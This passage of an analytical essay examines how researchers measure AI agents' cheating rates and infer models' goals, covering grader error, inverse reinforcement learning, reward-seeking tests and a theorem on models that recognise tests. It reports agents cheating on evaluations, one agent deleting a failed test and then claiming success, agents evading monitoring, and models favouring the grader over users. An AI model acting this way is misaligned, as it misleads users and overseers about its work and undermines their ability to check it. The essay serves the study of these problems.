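The security startup Gray Swan publishes rates even lower than the one in the example. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios: 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's front page gives no error rates for the grading, but the scores limit how high the false-alarm rate could be. If the grader had flagged 2 percent of honest runs as cheating, Astra would have scored about 2 percent even if it never cheated. Barring luck, the false-alarm rate on Astra's runs was therefore at most about 0.8 percent.

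A low score doesn't limit missed cases in the same way. If the grader catches 90 percent of cheating, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.9 percent. If it catches only half, the upper end rises to 1.6 percent. Grading or sampling could easily explain the gap between Astra and Sol, but not the gap between Astra and Neon, as long as the grader is about equally likely to flag honest runs by either model. A false alarm rate of 0.8 percent would still leave Neon cheating in more than 7 percent of runs.

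The number of runs also matters. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant for each of the 25 scenarios, there would be 125 runs, and one run would be 0.8 percent of the total. Sol's score isn't a multiple of 0.8 percent, so there were probably more runs. An average over 25 scenarios can still hide a problem concentrated in one of them. An agent that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 also scores 0.8 percent.

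The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes using a language model to label transcripts. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its miss rate on cases of cheating that people had found. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds. That is safe when cheating is common, but when it is rare, false alarms can more easily outnumber missed cases. If the true rate is 20 percent and the monitor misses a tenth of the cases, the recorded rate will be below the true one as long as the monitor wrongly flags less than 2.5 percent of transcripts without cheating. If the true rate is 1 percent, the monitor must wrongly flag less than about 0.1 percent of them. The miss rate may also be higher than estimated, since the cases people found are probably easier to spot than the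 ones they overlooked.

Rates this low also occur outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent each. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. There are about 170 severe cases of each kind, few enough for people to read them all.

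Whether an auditor reports cheating as a share of all runs or only of successful ones can change the result more than any of these errors. Kouremetis reports that 37.1 percent of passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating, but because most runs failed, these passes made up only about 15 percent of all runs. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had reported cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs.

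### Recovering an objective that researchers put there

The rate of a behavior describes only that behavior, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the reward behind many behaviors. To test whether IRL works on language models, researchers can train a model on a known reward, use IRL to infer a reward from the model's outputs, and compare the two rewards.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained small models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then paired short continuations of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original, and treated the trained model's continuation as the preferred one. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the text and that preferences follow the Boltzmann formula. It produces a probability distribution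 over the weights rather than a single estimate.

The inferred reward ranked 75 percent of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77 percent for one with 8 billion. In a second test, with helpfulness as the objective, it ranked about 73 percent correctly for both models. Part of the remaining error comes from how the pairs were made. On a set of high-risk prompts, the original models produced toxic text only 12 to 26 percent of the time, so in many pairs neither continuation was toxic and the "preferred" label meant little. If outright toxicity were the only difference between the models, even a perfect detector would rank at most about 63 percent of such pairs correctly. The inferred reward probably also relies on subtler differences, some of which may be features of the trained model's text unrelated to toxicity.

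Bou and colleagues argue that processing the data in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's distribution, reduces the ambiguity of the reward. As evidence, they report that the logarithm of the distribution's overall spread (the determinant of its covariance matrix) fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. Because the smaller model's text features have about 2,000 dimensions, this drop means that the typical uncertainty about a single weight shrank by only about 16 percent. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same distribution whether the same data arrived in one batch or five. A narrower distribution shows that the method has become more confident, but not that it is right, and accuracy stayed about the same, at 76.0 percent with one round and 75.2 percent with five.

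A more demanding test is to train the original model on the inferred reward. Training on the reward from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, but with the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". An error in the reward that does little harm when ranking existing text can therefore matter a great deal when a model is trained on that reward.

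The method's uncertainty estimates also helped distinguish altered texts from normal ones. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the reward's uncertainty was higher for an affected text than for a normal one in 86 to 88 percent of random comparisons. For a standard toxicity score, the figure was 55 to 58 percent, barely better than chance.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) used a similar setup with 20,000 pairs per model but gave extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A model retrained on the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward.

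It is less clear whether the method also recovers the reward more faithfully. Patel and colleagues write that the version that finds failures without outside labels had the lowest error on the STARC distance, but their results table contradicts this. In the table, that version has an error of 0.82 or 0.85, depending on the base method, while standard IRL has about 0.7. The version that used correct toxicity labels to find failures had the lowest error, at 0.63 to 0.67. If the table is right, the reward that best separated toxic from harmless text was also among the furthest from the true reward, so good predictions would have been poor evidence that the method had found the goal.

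Emphasizing failures is also risky when the record contains errors. Suppose 5 percent of the pairs are mislabeled and the current reward correctly predicts 90 percent of true preferences. The reward will disagree with 14 percent of the labels, and 32 percent of those disagreements will be labeling errors. An algorithm that concentrates on the disagreements therefore trains on much noisier data than the full set of pairs. Patel and colleagues reduce the extra weight during training partly to avoid fitting noise, and they acknowledge that their method can wrongly treat an ambiguous preference as an error.

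### An agent with a goal in its prompt

Another way to know the true goal is to state it in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reach a goal square in a text-drawn maze. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on 300 grids of different sizes and wall densities, running each grid ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Because the model reasons in writing before it moves, they estimated its action probabilities by counting how often it made each move.

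The model chose an optimal move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Its accuracy was 100 percent with no walls and 67 percent in the densest mazes. Because it made more mistakes in harder mazes, an analyst who fitted the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β could wrongly conclude that the model gave less weight to reaching the goal in a maze than in an open grid.

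Rotating, mirroring or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to any measure. But the model did respond to objects that looked important. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of 100 runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. An analyst using IRL might infer a small reward for keys, while Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. More runs would only confirm the pattern, and moves alone can't settle whether it reflects a goal or a planning habit.

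For additional evidence, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activations, then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given that picture. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. But some bad moves would look optimal on a wrong map by chance, since two of the four directions are often optimal in an open grid. The result is most convincing for the sparser grids, where the share was 82 to 88 percent, and least convincing for the densest, where it was 37 percent.

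### Utilities from forced choices

When researchers have no known goal to check against, they often infer a model's preferences from its choices between described outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues represent each outcome's utility as a bell curve and use the overlap between two curves to predict how often the model will choose one outcome over the other. They report that larger models' choices fit such utilities more closely.

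A common criticism of this approach is that the preferences it measures are unstable. A forced choice always produces an answer, even if the model would have called the options equal, and pooling answers to several versions of a question can hide differences between them. If a model picks A over B 80 percent of the time with one wording and 40 percent with another, the pooled figure is 60 percent. The fitted utilities will then show a mild preference for A that matches neither wording, and more data will only make that figure more precise.

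Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how far such preferences move. Their models read short stories in which, for example, someone privately rates a friend's cake between one and five stars and must say something about it. The model chooses from eight phrases, listed in random order, by replying with a single letter, so grading errors are very unlikely. Murthy and colleagues then fit weights for three aims: being informative, being kind and coming across in a certain way. They used the Boltzmann choice formula and estimated its randomness from the same answers.

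Prompting the models to be informative or kind shifted the fitted weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shift people's. On answers that Murthy and colleagues held out, the fitted weights had half the mean squared error of random weights.

This sensitivity only partly supports the critics. A model that is supposed to follow instructions ought to weigh kindness differently when someone tells it to, just as an employee would, and a reward function can include the instruction as part of the situation. Instability is damaging when it comes from details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. An analyst can measure this by giving the model several wordings with the same meaning and checking whether its choices differ more than sampling variation would explain. If they do, a range of utilities may be more accurate than a single number.

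### Giving a model two conflicting beliefs

A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is a high score from its grader will usually behave alike, because graders mostly reward what users want. More records of ordinary behavior therefore do little to distinguish the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) distinguishes them by changing the model's beliefs about the grader, which should change the behavior of a reward-seeking model.

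Changing only those beliefs doesn't reveal the model's goal. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in code, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that its users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train the model on synthetic documents that state as fact that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, so that the two possible goals should lead to different choices.

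They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Ordinary behavior could not have provided this evidence about a goal, since the evidence depends on a situation in which the two goals conflict.

Random recording errors would only slightly shrink the difference between versions. A habit could be more misleading, because a model that likes list comprehensions would appear to side with whoever is said to want them. Repeating the test with the two preferences swapped would expose this. The test also depends on the model believing both claims about equally. A reward-seeker that doubted what it had learned about the grader could look as if it were serving its users.

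### When tests are recognizable

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests can fail to determine a model's goal even if the grading is perfect. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behavior only in a finite set of interactions.
- The model's policy may depend on signals that are correlated with being tested.
- At least two of the possible goals lead to the same behavior in all the tested interactions but to different behavior elsewhere.

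Under these assumptions, no test limited to those interactions can tell the two goals apart. Let z be whatever signal the model receives about being tested. The probability of a particular test record is then

Σ P(z) × Π P(oᵢ | earlier steps) × π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z)

where the sum runs over the possible signals, the product runs over the steps, oᵢ is what the evaluator presents at step i and aᵢ is the model's response. Only π depends on the goal, and it is the same for both goals in every tested interaction. Every possible record is therefore equally likely under either goal, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

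One could object that the third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, and that the proof would work just as well for a model that cannot recognize tests. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and notes that the tests are still useful for finding failures. A model's ability to recognize tests gives evaluators a reason to distrust the usual inference from test results to real use. If an evaluator draws 3,000 interactions at random from real use and finds no cheating, the true rate is probably below 0.1 percent. This inference assumes that the model treats the sampled interactions like any others. If the model can recognize them, even a perfect result may not carry over to real use.

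The dependence need not be strategic. Santos-Grueiro describes agents that cross a lava field on a grid. In every test, blue guardrails mark the safe path, but in real use they are missing half the time. One agent needs the guardrails to find its way, and another takes a risky shortcut whenever few are visible. Both pass every test. An evaluator can treat them alike when judging whether to expect trouble in real use, but the two agents need different remedies.

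The paper also limits how much a model's behavior can change:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any behavior, and I measures how much information the available signals give about which of the two is happening. If the best possible guess from those signals would be right 60 percent of the time, V is at most about 20 percentage points. At 51 percent, it is at most about 2 points. Making tests more realistic therefore gives a useful guarantee for common behaviors but a weak one for rare ones. Even at 51 percent, a model could cheat in 2 percent of real sessions and never in a test.

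Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as a model's internal representations, but acknowledges that nobody has reliably linked particular internal features to alignment. Evaluators can also draw on records of real use, such as the sessions Zhang studied. These records can't rule out behavior in situations that haven't yet occurred, but they avoid the problem of a model that behaves well only when someone tests it.

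### Is there evidence of computational hardness?

None of these studies could have shown the computational hardness that theory predicts for goals such as large parities. Bou and colleagues assume a reward that is linear in fixed features, as do Patel and colleagues when describing their method, and linear goals are among the easiest to infer under random noise. Murthy and colleagues fit only five parameters. Arghal and colleagues already knew the goal, and the audits of cheating estimate how often a known behavior occurs. The remaining errors have more ordinary explanations, such as uninformative pairs, a wrong model of the agent or an unreliable grader.

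In the parity experiment from *Learning through Internalization*, a network failed to learn from situations and noisy final answers. But standard training methods have trouble with large parities even when the answers are correct, so the failure doesn't show that noise was responsible.

The lack of evidence that noise makes models' goals too hard to compute is only weak reassurance, because researchers have mostly tested goals that their methods were built to find. An observer who encountered such a problem might blame insufficient data or conclude that the model had no consistent goal. In a direct test, one team would train agents to follow hidden rules of increasing size, then give a second team two sets of records of the agents' actions, one accurate and one with 5 percent of the actions flipped. Noise would be the cause of the difficulty if the time needed to recover the rules grew slowly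 with their size using the accurate records but much faster using the noisy ones, even with plenty of data. That result would show that the problem can arise in a trained model, but not how often it arises in models that weren't designed to have it.
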